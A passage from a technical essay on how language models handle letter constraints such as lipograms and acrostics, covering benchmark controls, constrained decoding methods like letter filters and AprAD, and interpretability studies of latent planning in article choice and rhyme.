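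"Largely" matters here because the failed texts probably still followed the rule in part. The benchmark also scores each text from 0 to 1 for partial compliance. For lipograms, the average score was 48.6 percentage points above the pass rate of 51%, so the failed texts averaged at least 0.98. If the score is the share of characters that obey the ban, ordinary prose would score about 0.96 for letters like these. The failed texts would then contain the banned letter at most about half as often as ordinary prose does.

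Such a mixture could come from weak rule tracking, which is the obvious explanation, or from uneven letter knowledge. A model might identify words containing w reliably but words containing i poorly. It would then keep nearly all its w-lipograms and fail nearly all its i-lipograms, again with early violations. The topic could also produce such a mixture, as with the essay about renewable energy.

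The published outputs could be used to test these explanations, since each predicts a different pattern of violations. If letter knowledge is responsible, models should pass with some banned letters and fail with others. If the topic is responsible, the first violation should usually be a word from the prompt, with few violations after it. If the rule never took effect, the banned letter should keep appearing to the end of the text, whatever the letter or topic.

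### Asking about the words afterwards

Another control is to ask the model about the words that broke the rule. Suppose a model writes "Rain was falling on the harbour by six" in a lipogram without e. The tester then asks whether *the* contains an e. If the model says no, it probably didn't know the word's letters. If it says yes, it more likely lost track of the rule or failed to look ahead.

A yes alone is weak evidence, because some models, including Gemma 2 9B, answer yes far too often. Such a model would "recognise" all its offending words even if it had no information about their spelling. The tester therefore has to ask about harmless words from the same text too. A model that answers yes for 95% of the offending words and 10% of the harmless ones can tell them apart, whereas one that answers yes for 95% and 85% is mostly answering yes regardless of the word.

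The harmless words should also be about as long as the offending ones. When Xiong and colleagues asked Gemma how many different letters a word contained, its errors grew with the length of the word. If the offending words were longer on average, a difference in the answers might be due only to word length.

The tester should also limit the answer to one token, so that the model can't spell the word out first. Even then, the question tests how the model reads a word rather than how it chooses one.

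The first step is to check where the forbidden letter appeared. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which scored the whole response, 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failed lipograms failed only because of a note about the task. In a typical case, the model wrote an essay without the letter j, then added a note saying that the essay did not use the letter j. GPT-5.4 Pro would surely recognise the j in the note if asked, but its answer would not show anything about how it wrote the essay.

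Texts that pass can need checking too. Melcer and colleagues had human raters look for lipograms that evaded the ban by switching to a foreign language, adding unnecessary accents or using Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A model that did this without software restricting its choices would show good letter knowledge, since it has to know where the letter is to disguise it, but it would not show lookahead.

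### Models that see the letters

If a token-based model fails a constraint and a byte-level model of similar size passes, a likely cause is that tokenization hides the letters from the first model. If both fail, the cause is probably something else.

Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *ByGPT5*, compared byte-level and token-based models on poetry. They trained byte-level models of 74 to 289 million parameters to compare with two versions of GPT-2, which have 124 and 355 million. They also compared ByT5, an existing byte-level model, with its token-based relative mT5, both with about 300 million. All the models were then trained on four-line English and German poems labeled for rhyme scheme, meter and amount of alliteration. To test each model, the researchers gave it a set of labels and used classifiers to check whether its poem matched them.

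The ByGPT5 models beat the GPT-2 models on rhyme by 5% to 20%, and ByT5 beat mT5 by about 5%, but there was little difference on meter. We would expect roughly this if letter knowledge were the cause, because a word's last letters often indicate the sounds that make it rhyme, while meter depends on syllables and stress. Human judges also put ByGPT5's rhymes just behind those of human poets and well ahead of GPT-2's, many of which were imperfect.

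Rhyme also requires looking ahead, since the rest of the line has to lead up to the rhyming word. Yet better access to letters improved the results, so a failure at the end of a line is not necessarily a failure to plan.

All the models did worst on alliteration, which depends largely on the sounds at the beginning of words, so access to the letters was not enough. The labels may be part of the reason, because they only divided whole poems into low, medium and high alliteration. When the models learned from just 5% of the English poems, the differences between them became much smaller. The byte-level models apparently needed many examples before the extra information helped.

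The late-2022 version of ChatGPT had a different problem. When Belouadi and Eger asked it for poems with particular rhyme schemes, it tended to rhyme in arbitrary places, even when they gave it examples. It could find rhymes but not put them where the instruction required, which looks more like a failure to track the rule than a lack of knowledge.

The ByGPT5 study did not test acrostics or lipograms, and its models responded to labels they had seen throughout training rather than to free instructions. Its comparison of models is also less even than the parameter counts suggest, because a byte-level model makes one forward pass per byte and so does several times as many calculations per word. The smallest ByGPT5 was only slightly faster than a GPT-2 nearly five times its size. The extra passes might help a model track a rule or look ahead, as well as spell.

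Newer byte-level models such as Bolmo would allow a better test. Researchers could give ordinary and terminal acrostics to Bolmo and to the version of Olmo 3 that had the same further training. If Bolmo did better on both kinds of acrostic and the gap between the two kinds stayed the same, hidden letters would not be the reason for the gap. If the gap closed, hidden letters would be a large part of the reason.

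### No reasoning before the answer

To keep a model from listing the endings of a terminal acrostic in advance, the tester has to switch off the model's reasoning, require the reply to begin with the first word of the text, and score everything in the reply. Asking the model not to plan is weaker, because it may plan anyway.

A model may score lower without reasoning even if it can still look ahead, because reasoning also helps it spell words, count sentences and correct mistakes. Reasoning helped even with Spelling Bee, which hardly requires lookahead. The tester therefore needs the ordinary acrostic as a control here too. If switching off reasoning makes the model fail at terminal acrostics but not ordinary ones, the model was probably relying on explicit planning for the endings. If it gets worse at both, it may have been using reasoning to work out the letters or count the sentences.

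If the terminal acrostics survive, and the prompt also fixed the number of words in each sentence, implicit planning becomes a serious possibility.

As a further control, software can check the letters for the model. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) reports that models trained on books without the letter e still sometimes write an e, and that a letter filter removes these errors. Any difficulty that remains with a filter in place can't come from letting a forbidden token through.

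### Reading the results together

Each control has its own weaknesses, so a diagnosis is much more reliable when two or three of them agree. The published scores are consistent with models not looking far enough ahead in terminal acrostics and applying the rule too weakly in lipograms, but the scores come from different models and lack most of the comparisons below.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis it supports |
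|---|---|
| Passes ordinary and second-word acrostics, fails terminal acrostics and given last words | Too little lookahead |
| Ends sentences in given words, fails terminal acrostics | Poor letter knowledge, specifically in finding words by their initials |
| Begins sentences with given words in the right order, fails ordinary acrostics | Poor letter knowledge, in spelling the target or finding initials |
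| Fails ordinary acrostics and also puts given first words in the wrong order | Poor rule tracking |
| Avoids a long list of common words, fails when the prompt names their shared letter | Poor letter knowledge |
| Can tell its offending words from harmless ones, but uses the banned letter throughout the text | Poor rule tracking |
| Can tell its offending words from harmless ones, and breaks the ban mainly after openings such as *Las* | Too little lookahead |
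| Byte-level version passes, token-based version with the same training fails | Poor letter knowledge in the token-based version, unless the extra passes explain it |
| Without reasoning, still passes ordinary acrostics but now fails terminal ones | Reliance on explicit planning |
| Passes ordinary acrostics, fails terminal ones, with no other test | None: too little lookahead and an unfamiliar rule both fit |
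| Avoids one rare word, fails lipograms | None: the letter gives far more chances to fail |
| Low pass rate on lipograms, with no information about where the violations fall | None |
| Says that its offending words contain the letter, with no harmless words for comparison | None |
| Passes terminal acrostics with reasoning allowed | None about implicit planning |
| Fails because of a heading, a note or a refusal | None |

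## What goes wrong when software enforces the letters?

A letter filter guarantees that a lipogram passes a letter count. Before the model writes anything, the software goes through the vocabulary and lists every token that contains the banned letter, in upper or lower case. At each step it sets the probability of the listed tokens to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again, and draws the next token from what is left. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, each allowed token gets the probability

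$$q(x^{\ell} \mid x^{<\ell}) = \frac{p(x^{\ell} \mid x^{<\ell})}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in A} p(v \mid x^{<\ell}).$$

Every letter in the finished text belongs to one of its tokens, so the banned letter has no way in.

$Z$ is the share of the model's probability that the filter keeps. If $Z$ is 0.98, the filter changes almost nothing. If it is 0.001, the filter multiplies every remaining probability by a thousand, and the text continues with something the model had given almost no chance. The software has to compute $Z$ anyway, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that a low value is an easy way to detect a dead end.

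With a filter in place, a model can obey the rule without knowing which letters words contain or keeping track of the rule. In the experiments, some of the remaining failures appear to come from a lack of lookahead, but others have different causes.

### Forcing only the first word of a line

A filter should do the least harm where a constraint needs the least lookahead, as in an ordinary acrostic. In *Acrostic Poem Generation*, Agarwal and Kann (2020) built a small neural network that wrote acrostics of four to eight lines. Their software restricted only the first word of each line. Three times in ten, it removed the words with the wrong initial and let the model sample from the rest. Otherwise it took the five words with the right initial that were closest in meaning to the acrostic's target word and used the one the model gave the highest probability.

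Human raters scored the poems from 1 to 5. In versions without the topic-related first words, forcing the initials lowered fluency from 3.60 to 3.51 and the overall score from 2.62 to 2.59. The score for how much the result rhymed and looked like a poem fell the most, from 3.59 to 3.25, but this may be noise because the initials should hardly affect it.

Enforcing the letters probably lowers the quality of poems somewhat more than these figures suggest. The network received the letters of the target word as input, and it largely produced the acrostic even when nothing forced it to. The poems were also not very good to begin with (human poems scored 3.67 overall), so they had less quality to lose.

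### Necktubes and unches

Lipograms are much harder for a filter to handle. Melcer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, five writing tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie. They paired each task with an instruction to avoid each of the five vowels in turn, which made 25 prompts, and generated up to 200 tokens per prompt with each of four sampling methods.

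A model was asked to explain how to tie a tie without using the letter *i*. With no filter, its instructions began with "an elegant necktie knot". With a filter blocking the letter, they began with "an elegant necktube knot" and later measured the tie in *unches*. The model had apparently started to write *necktie*, and the filter blocked the end of the word when it was too late to choose another.

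The damage can also spread to letters that the filter allows. One story written under a filter that banned only e opens in a quaint town with "a kindly cobblep" who "dwlt with his donk mulk". Near the end, phrases like "who hd lvd n ths tow n yrs ag" also drop a, i and o in places. Once the text contained enough words with missing vowels, more such words became the most likely continuation. Other filtered texts contain accented letters, as in *Moná Licá*, or Cyrillic ones, which their filters did not block.

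Four AI researchers rated each text's quality, regardless of whether it obeyed the rule. They also rated how well each text kept to the rule's intent, and any text with the banned letter automatically got the lowest score on this second rating.

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Intent of the rule (1 to 3) | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Letter filter | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
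| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

All 25 unfiltered texts got the lowest score for intent, so the instruction alone never produced a proper lipogram. The filter removed every violation but lowered quality by more than a point. AprAD, the researchers' method, also removed every violation and kept nearly all the quality.

### Going back to an earlier choice

ASAp and AprAD both use the dead ends they have already met to correct the choices that led there. ASAp, which comes from Park and colleagues' *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, lets the model write until it breaks the rule. It then subtracts the probability of that failed text from every choice along the way and starts again from the beginning. If $x_1 \dots x_m$ is the failed text, the new probability of its $i$-th token is proportional to

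$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - P(x_i \dots x_m \mid x_{<i}).$$

The second term is the chance of then failing in exactly this way. If most texts that begin with a token fail, the token loses most of its probability as ASAp finds those failures. The first text that succeeds is an exact sample from the ideal distribution, as in rejection sampling.

A lipogram rules out far too many texts to find one by one. Melcer and colleagues stopped each run after 2,000 model calls, and by then ASAp often had only a few words without a violation. For the tie without i, it had "To create". ASAp's low quality score therefore mostly reflects how little it wrote.

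AprAD (Approximately Aligned Decoding) makes the same subtraction but does not start over. It goes through the failed text from the beginning and keeps each token with a probability equal to the ratio of its new probability to its old one, or always if the ratio is above 1. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and the model continues from there. The subtraction hardly changes the probabilities early in the text, so AprAD usually goes back only a few tokens.

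To illustrate the problem, the researchers use a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, under a rule that bans AA. The table gives the expected number of each string in 24 attempts.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ideal distribution | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Letter filter | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| AprAD | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The filter turns all six AAs into ABs because it can change only the last letter. After AprAD produces an AA, the probability of starting with A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so AprAD keeps the first A two times in three. Four of the six AAs therefore become ABs, and the other two start again with B. The result is closer to the ideal, but AB is still too common because AprAD corrects the first letter only after a failure.

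The distortion is worse if B rarely follows A. If the model gave B one chance in ten thousand after an A, the ideal distribution would almost never produce AB, but the filter would still produce it half the time. *Necktube* is the same kind of error in real text. With AprAD, the instructions began with "an elegant neckwear look".

### Unfamiliar text or missing lookahead?

A filter that bans the letter e also pushes a model into text unlike its training data, because almost nobody writes without that letter. The model might write such text badly even if it never reached a dead end.

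An older experiment gives some idea of how large this problem is. For *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, presented at a workshop in October 2022, Roush and colleagues collected the known English books without e: *Gadsby*, *A Void* and most of Christian Bök's *Eunoia*, in which each chapter uses only one vowel. They measured the perplexity of a medium-sized GPT-2 (how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better) on held-out passages before and after training it further on these books.

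| GPT-2 | Perplexity | Perplexity with filter | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 237.37 | 211.53 | 28.2% | 0% |
| 5 passes through the books | 78.24 | 77.99 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20 passes through the books | 75.58 | 75.10 | 0.3% | 0% |

The paper does not define the errors, which could be a share of tokens, words or texts. It presents the lower perplexity with the filter as an advantage of the method, but the filter could not have raised perplexity on these test passages. They contain no e, so every token in them is allowed, and the filter divides its probability by $Z$, the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. The ratio of the perplexity with the filter to the perplexity without it is the geometric average of $Z$. For the untrained model it is 211.53/237.37, or 0.89, so GPT-2 gave about 11% of its probability to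 tokens with an e. Training reduced this to less than 1%.

Removing the tokens that contain e made books written without the letter only slightly easier to predict, while training on those books cut the perplexity by two thirds. Prose without e is therefore unfamiliar to the model in many ways besides the missing letter, and a filter doesn't show which of the allowed words such a book would use. Some of the gain from training must come from learning the names and style of these books, since the training and test passages came from the same books.

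These perplexities can't show how much damage a filter does, because the model was reading prose by people who had already avoided the dead ends. When a filtered model wrote its own text, Roush and colleagues sometimes got gibberish, repetition or computer code. These failures were more likely when the filter removed more tokens or more probable ones, which fits both explanations.

AprAD separates them better. Its texts also lack the banned letter, so they should be about as unlike the training data as the filter's, but they lost only 0.16 points of quality, compared with 1.12 for the filter's. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the filter's inability to revise earlier choices, and the unfamiliar text that did the most harm, such as "dwlt", itself came from dead ends. The numbers are rough, because only one person rated each text and the gap between AprAD and the filter is a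 little over two standard errors. AprAD's texts also have oddities, such as a critique of the *Mona Lisa*, written without the letter a, that attributes the painting to "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci".

Even so, a *necktube* doesn't show that the model can't look ahead. The filter checks the letters of only the next token, so to avoid starting *necktie*, the model would have to use the fact that the word contains an i. The cause could therefore still be poor letter knowledge. The model also might not have been applying the rule at all, since it broke the rule in every unfiltered text. In that case, it assigned probabilities as if *necktie* were available, and nothing in the context indicated that software would block the end of the word. The filter's damage shows what a text loses without any lookahead, not what the model could do if it followed the instruction.

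Many of these dead ends also occur inside words because of tokenization. Roush and colleagues recommend models whose vocabulary consists of whole words, such as Transformer-XL, which has 267,735 of them. A filter on such a model would remove *necktie* whole, never just half of it. The remaining dead ends would be like the one after *Las*, where the problem is the next word, and these are more informative about planning.

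### Twenty drafts of *Gatsby*

Beam search provides some lookahead without any repairs by writing several texts in parallel. The software extends each partial text with its most likely next tokens, adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each text, and keeps the few texts with the highest totals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that has written *neck* gives *t* a probability of 0.7 and *wear* 0.05, and that after *neckt* the best allowed continuation is *ube*, with 0.0001. Software that keeps only one text takes the *t* and ends up with *necktube*. Software that keeps two texts holds on to both options for one more step, then chooses *neckwear*, at 0.05, over *necktube*, at 0.00007. This works only if the software compares the model's original probabilities. If it renormalised them after removing the banned continuations, *ube* could look almost certain, and the software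 would choose *necktube*.

Balasubramanian and colleagues combined a letter filter with a search over 20 texts to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without the letter e. They used T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which they first trained further on ordinary paraphrases. The software generated several versions of each paragraph, chose the one closest in meaning to the original and corrected its grammar. The similarity scores in the next table compare numerical representations of the original and the rewrite, where 1 means they are identical.

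| Version | Similarity to the original | Grammar mistakes per paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The original novel | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Every e deleted | 0.61 | 29.26 |
| Synonyms without e where possible | 0.67 | 24.85 |
| T5 | 0.69 | 10.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.65 | 16.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.71 | 1.08 |

Llama 3 made fewer grammar mistakes than Fitzgerald, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers corrected its text with the same grammar checker they used to count the mistakes. The similarity scores aren't very informative either, because deleting every e makes the novel almost unreadable but still scores 0.61, only 0.10 below the best model.

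The scores also don't reflect some errors that are easy to see in the text. Near the start of the novel, the narrator's father gives him some advice, introduced by "he told me". Both *he* and *me* contain an e, and Llama 3 wrote "I told him", so the son now advises the father. A little later, the narrator comes back from the East, which becomes "Coming back to India" in the lipogram. Both passages are grammatical and would pass a filter. A writer who looked ahead might have rebuilt the first one around *my dad*, as the model did elsewhere on the page.

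The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and having Llama 3 rewrite the first 200 paragraphs again. Without the training on paraphrases, similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.30 and grammar mistakes rose from 0.88 to 26.47 per paragraph. Similarity fell only to 0.68 without beam search and the choice among several versions.

This seems to contradict the results with Mistral, where going back to earlier choices made most of the difference. The crude similarity score may account for part of the disagreement. The tasks also differ. A model that paraphrases has an original sentence to work from, and training on paraphrases may have made it much more likely to depart from the original wording and so less likely to reach a dead end. The training can't have helped by making e-less prose familiar, because the paraphrases were ordinary English with plenty of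 e's. Beam search can avoid a dead end only if one of its 20 texts made different choices earlier and hasn't been discarded by the time the trouble appears, and the most probable texts are often nearly the same.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also banned other letters and groups of letters. Banning a single vowel was no harder than banning a consonant of similar frequency. For letters more common than u, the output's similarity to the novel fell steadily as the banned letters' share of ordinary text grew. They call this decline exponential in one place and linear in another, and their plots fit a straight line up to a share of about 40%. Above that share, the output had almost nothing in common with the novel. When they banned all five vowels, the model produced rows of brackets. Lookahead would not have helped there, because hardly any English words were left.

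A search can also discourage a letter without banning it. *Learning to Align* (2025), which is mainly about reading handwriting, tests this on stories by Llama 3.1. The prompt told the model to avoid a, e or l, and the search gave a lower score to texts that contained the letter. The violation rate for e fell only from 10.60% to 8.66%. The paper defines this rate as the percentage of stories with at least one violation, but the rates before the penalty (6.48% for a, 10.60% for e and 3.02% for l) are close to the shares of these letters in ordinary text, counting spaces. If the rates are actually letter shares, Llama 3.1 largely ignored the instruction, and the penalty had little effect because every text in the search contained the letter many times.

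### Copying the promising drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo methods also write several texts at once, but they choose among them at random, in proportion to a weight. A simple version for a lipogram repeats three steps:

1. Extend every partial text by one token, using the letter filter.
2. Multiply the weight of each text by its $Z$ at that step.
3. Draw a new set of texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts are copied and unpromising ones disappear, and make the weights equal again.

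The second step corrects the filter's main error. The filter raised the probability of the token from $p$ to $p/Z$, and multiplying by $Z$ undoes this. A text that has reached *neckt* might have a $Z$ of 0.001 at the next token, compared with 0.9 for one that has reached *neckwear*, so the second is 900 times as likely to be kept. With enough texts, the results approach the ideal distribution, whereas beam search looks for the most probable text.

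Loula and colleagues found that such methods let smaller models outperform larger ones, including some with additional training for the task. But the methods lower a draft's weight only when it reaches a dead end. In a terminal acrostic, a letter filter removes nothing until the last word of the sentence. If only one draft in fifty leads up to a word with the right initial, a set of ten will usually contain none.

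Newer methods try to estimate earlier whether a text can still succeed. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two. The first removes every token that would make it impossible to satisfy the rule within the allowed length. This helps with code, where a model can keep opening brackets until it has no room to close them. It would do nothing for a lipogram, because some allowed token can always follow, even if it is *ube*.

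Their second method approximates the lookahead term of the ideal rule by estimating how likely success is. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, on samples from the language model. It is simple enough that a computer can add up the probabilities of all its possible continuations, which is not feasible for the language model. The software can then lower the probability of a token such as *Las* before the language model writes it.

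Dang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to write commands in a strict format. An ordinary filter with reweighting got 69.7% of the commands right with 16 texts at once. The second method got 70.5% with 4 texts and 71.6% with 16, but took about ten times as long per token as unrestricted writing. With a smaller hidden Markov model, it got 71.5% with 16 texts and took about three times as long as unrestricted writing. In a second task, writing database queries, the second method did better than the filter with 8 texts (69.1% against 67.2%) but worse with only one (56.2% against 59.8%). With a single text, there is no alternative to choose when the estimate is wrong.

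None of their tasks involved letters, and the gains may not carry over to the hardest lipograms. Melcer and colleagues warn that such estimates become inaccurate when almost any continuation soon breaks the rule, and most English sentences contain an e within their first few words.

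## Do models choose a future word before they write toward it?

Software can supply lookahead from outside, but a model may also have its own. Its activations could represent a word it has yet to write, and that representation could influence the words before it. Pass rates can't show whether this happens, so researchers look for the representation in the activations and alter it to see how the text changes.

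*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, also called implicit planning. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and internally represents some word or concept $t$.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k$ is greater than 1.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words before $t$ that make $t$ fit.

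Because $k$ is greater than 1, at least one other token must come before $t$, and backward planning concerns the choice of those tokens. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent *Austin* as soon as it reads *Texas*, and it may fail to write *Austin* if researchers remove that representation. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model can predict *is* without representing the name of the capital.

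### Why a probe is not enough

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes that predict a later word from the model's current activations. A successful probe meets neither condition, because it shows only that the activations contain information about the later word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes the even numbers in order. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though writing the sequence doesn't require a plan.

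Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a probing experiment by Dong and colleagues (2025). They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the text switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the original animal stayed. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so the model may have worked out the animal again from there. Still, the information the probe found had little influence on the choice. The sentences also did not build toward a particular animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious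 fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine tested two explanations for why a model's activations at one word contain information that helps with later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the information that helps with the next word also happens to help later. They trained models in a way that removed any incentive to prepare for later words, and compared them with ordinary ones. Models trained on an artificial task clearly pre-cached information. The results for ordinary language fit breadcrumbs better, though pre-caching increased with model size.

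This distinction does not settle whether a model plans. A representation of *accountant* that leads a model to write *an* looks like a breadcrumb because it helps with the next word, but backward planning also requires such a representation.

### From *accountant* to *an*

The choice between *a* and *an* is about the smallest case of backward planning in English, and the closest studied case to a letter constraint, because the article depends on the opening sound of a word the model hasn't written yet. It resembles the *an* before *umbrella* in the terminal acrostic on SUN, except that in Hanna and Ameisen's task the meaning of the sentence, rather than a letter rule, determines the noun.

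The test used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which call for *an*. Each prompt began with a completed example, as in "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with *an*, because the natural answer is *accountant*. A model that always wrote *a* would be right 77% of the time, so the 105 descriptions that need *an* are the real test.

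Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them were right on more than 80% of the descriptions that need *a*. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose *an*. The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose it, and the 14B model was right on more than 80% of the descriptions that need it.

To see how the models did this, the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of one part of a layer using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and label each one based on the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose scores it raises.

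In the 14B model, features for *accountant* are already active at the word *is*, before the model has written *an*. They activate other features that promote tokens like *acc*, and these activate features that raise the score of *an*. The *accountant* features seem to be the same ones that represent the word in any other text, rather than special planning features.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this account of the network by changing the features. Where a model had correctly chosen *an*, they set the features for the planned noun to zero, and the probability of *an* fell. Where a model had wrongly chosen *a*, they multiplied those features by five, and the probability of *an* rose sharply. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. None of the changes had much effect when the description needed *a*, probably because *a* is the default and a model can get it right without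 planning the noun.

The *accountant* feature might instead raise the score of *an* directly, because the two words often occur together. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment while holding all the other features fixed, so that the noun's features could only affect the output directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now did harm about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, including the ones for *an*.

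Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have at least part of the same mechanism. When these models wrongly chose *a*, far fewer features for the noun were active than when they chose *an*. The smallest models rarely had any of these features active. So larger models do better on this task partly because they represent the coming noun more reliably.

### Is "an accountant" one long word?

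Hanna and Ameisen consider the objection that this isn't planning, because a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens. Writing *an* would then be like writing *ant* at the start of *antidisestablishmentarianism*, and nobody would say the model had planned the rest of that word.

They respond with a second task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". It has to write *is* before *1* and *are* before any larger number. A phrase like "is 1 dog" is much less likely to be a stored unit. The 360 examples use every pair of different numbers from 1 to 9 with each of ten animals, so 80 of them should need *is*. The 8B and 14B models got all 80 right, the 4B model scored just below chance, and smaller models mostly failed. The small models could do the arithmetic, since they still gave the right number after the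 wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". In these examples, features for *1* activated features for *is*. Removing these features generally made the models worse at the task, and boosting them made the models better.

This reply is good, but a writer can choose the verb without having decided to write *1*. The writer only needs to know how many dogs are left, which is a fact in the story, and could continue with "only one" or "a single dog". The articles don't have this problem, because "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper" can describe the same person, so the facts alone don't determine the article. Each task therefore avoids a weakness of the other, but neither rules out both explanations.

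I think two other results count more directly against a stored unit. If the article and noun formed one unit, we would expect them to appear together. But when the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant". And when the researchers boosted the noun's features midway through unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put *a* or *an* before it.

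The ability is also inconsistent. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is *el* or *la*, the Qwen3 models never got more than 60% of the *la* cases right, and few features for the coming noun were active. Results were better in Chinese, which uses measure words that depend on the noun, a little like *loaf* in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the features for one noun with those for another in ten example sentences, the measure word changed to match in about 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models.

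Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same behaviour in more models. They used pairs of questions with answers such as *an eye* and *a heart*, and altered the activations at the end of one question to push the answer toward the other noun. In all 23 models, from 1B to 32B parameters, the choice of article shifted toward the one that fits that noun.

This may be compatible with the finding that the smallest Qwen3 models never choose *an*, because the two studies used different measures. Hanna and Ameisen counted only the most probable next token, so a model that gave *an* a 40% chance and *a* a 50% chance would fail. Maar and colleagues counted any shift. But their method also carries over everything that differs between the two groups of questions, which could include a direct preference for *an*, so it can't show on its own that the noun determined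 the article.

The researchers tried to rule out this kind of explanation for *is* and *are*, using Gemma 3 27B. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost. Steering the model toward the answer 1 made it write *is* 93% of the time and give the number as *1* 58% of the time. When the researchers added *is* to the prompt instead, the model never wrote *1*, so the wrong number must have come from the steering and not from the verb. However, this example was unusually good. Across all the test questions, steering changed the number from 3 to 1 in 9% of answers and never from 1 to 3.

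### A rabbit at the end of the line

In the tasks so far, the model prepares for the word after the next one, but a rhyme can be a whole line away. GPT-3's weak second rhymes once looked like evidence that models did not prepare for rhymes at all.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the experiment that changed this view. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Maar and colleagues, features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for *green*, the line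 ended in *green*, even though it doesn't rhyme.

This looks like both kinds of planning. The *rabbit* features affected the last word, which is forward planning. They also affected the words before it, since *starving* suits a rabbit and *powerful* suits a habit.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, summarises how strong the evidence was. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for some other word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 84%. When the researchers tried suppression and injection at different positions in the carrot poem, the ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

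The evidence for backward planning is more limited than for forward planning because it consists mainly of a few persuasive examples. People outside Anthropic also can't repeat the experiment, since the model and the transcoder are private. Later studies used open models instead.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that was cheap enough to use on many models. They collected lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with *light*, with 85 lines per family for building the intervention and 20 for testing it. To steer a model from one family to another, they subtracted the average activations at the end of lines in the first family, $\bar{x}_1$, from those in the second, $\bar{x}_2$:

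$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1).$$

They added $s$ to the model's activations at one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line normally. A model wrote 1,000 couplets for each family.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one did without steering. But this is weak evidence that the models chose a rhyme in advance, because the steering changes the word they have to rhyme with. If it makes a model process *brick* as if it were *pain*, the model will find a rhyme for *pain* even if it writes the second line with no plan and uses the first line only when it reaches the last word.

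The words in the middle of the line are much more informative. One first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but steering it toward a rhyme in *-ain* made "sun and rain" more likely than "every trick" after *enduring*. In another couplet, steering changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in golden light", so the change began four words before the rhyme.

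To measure this over thousands of lines, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line and had the model write the last word again. The remaining text, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't indicate that the next word should rhyme with *brick*. If the model still writes *-ick* words more often than at the end of lines written for other rhymes, the earlier words must lead toward that sound. This happened in all 23 models. Lines written under steering led toward the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led toward the original one.

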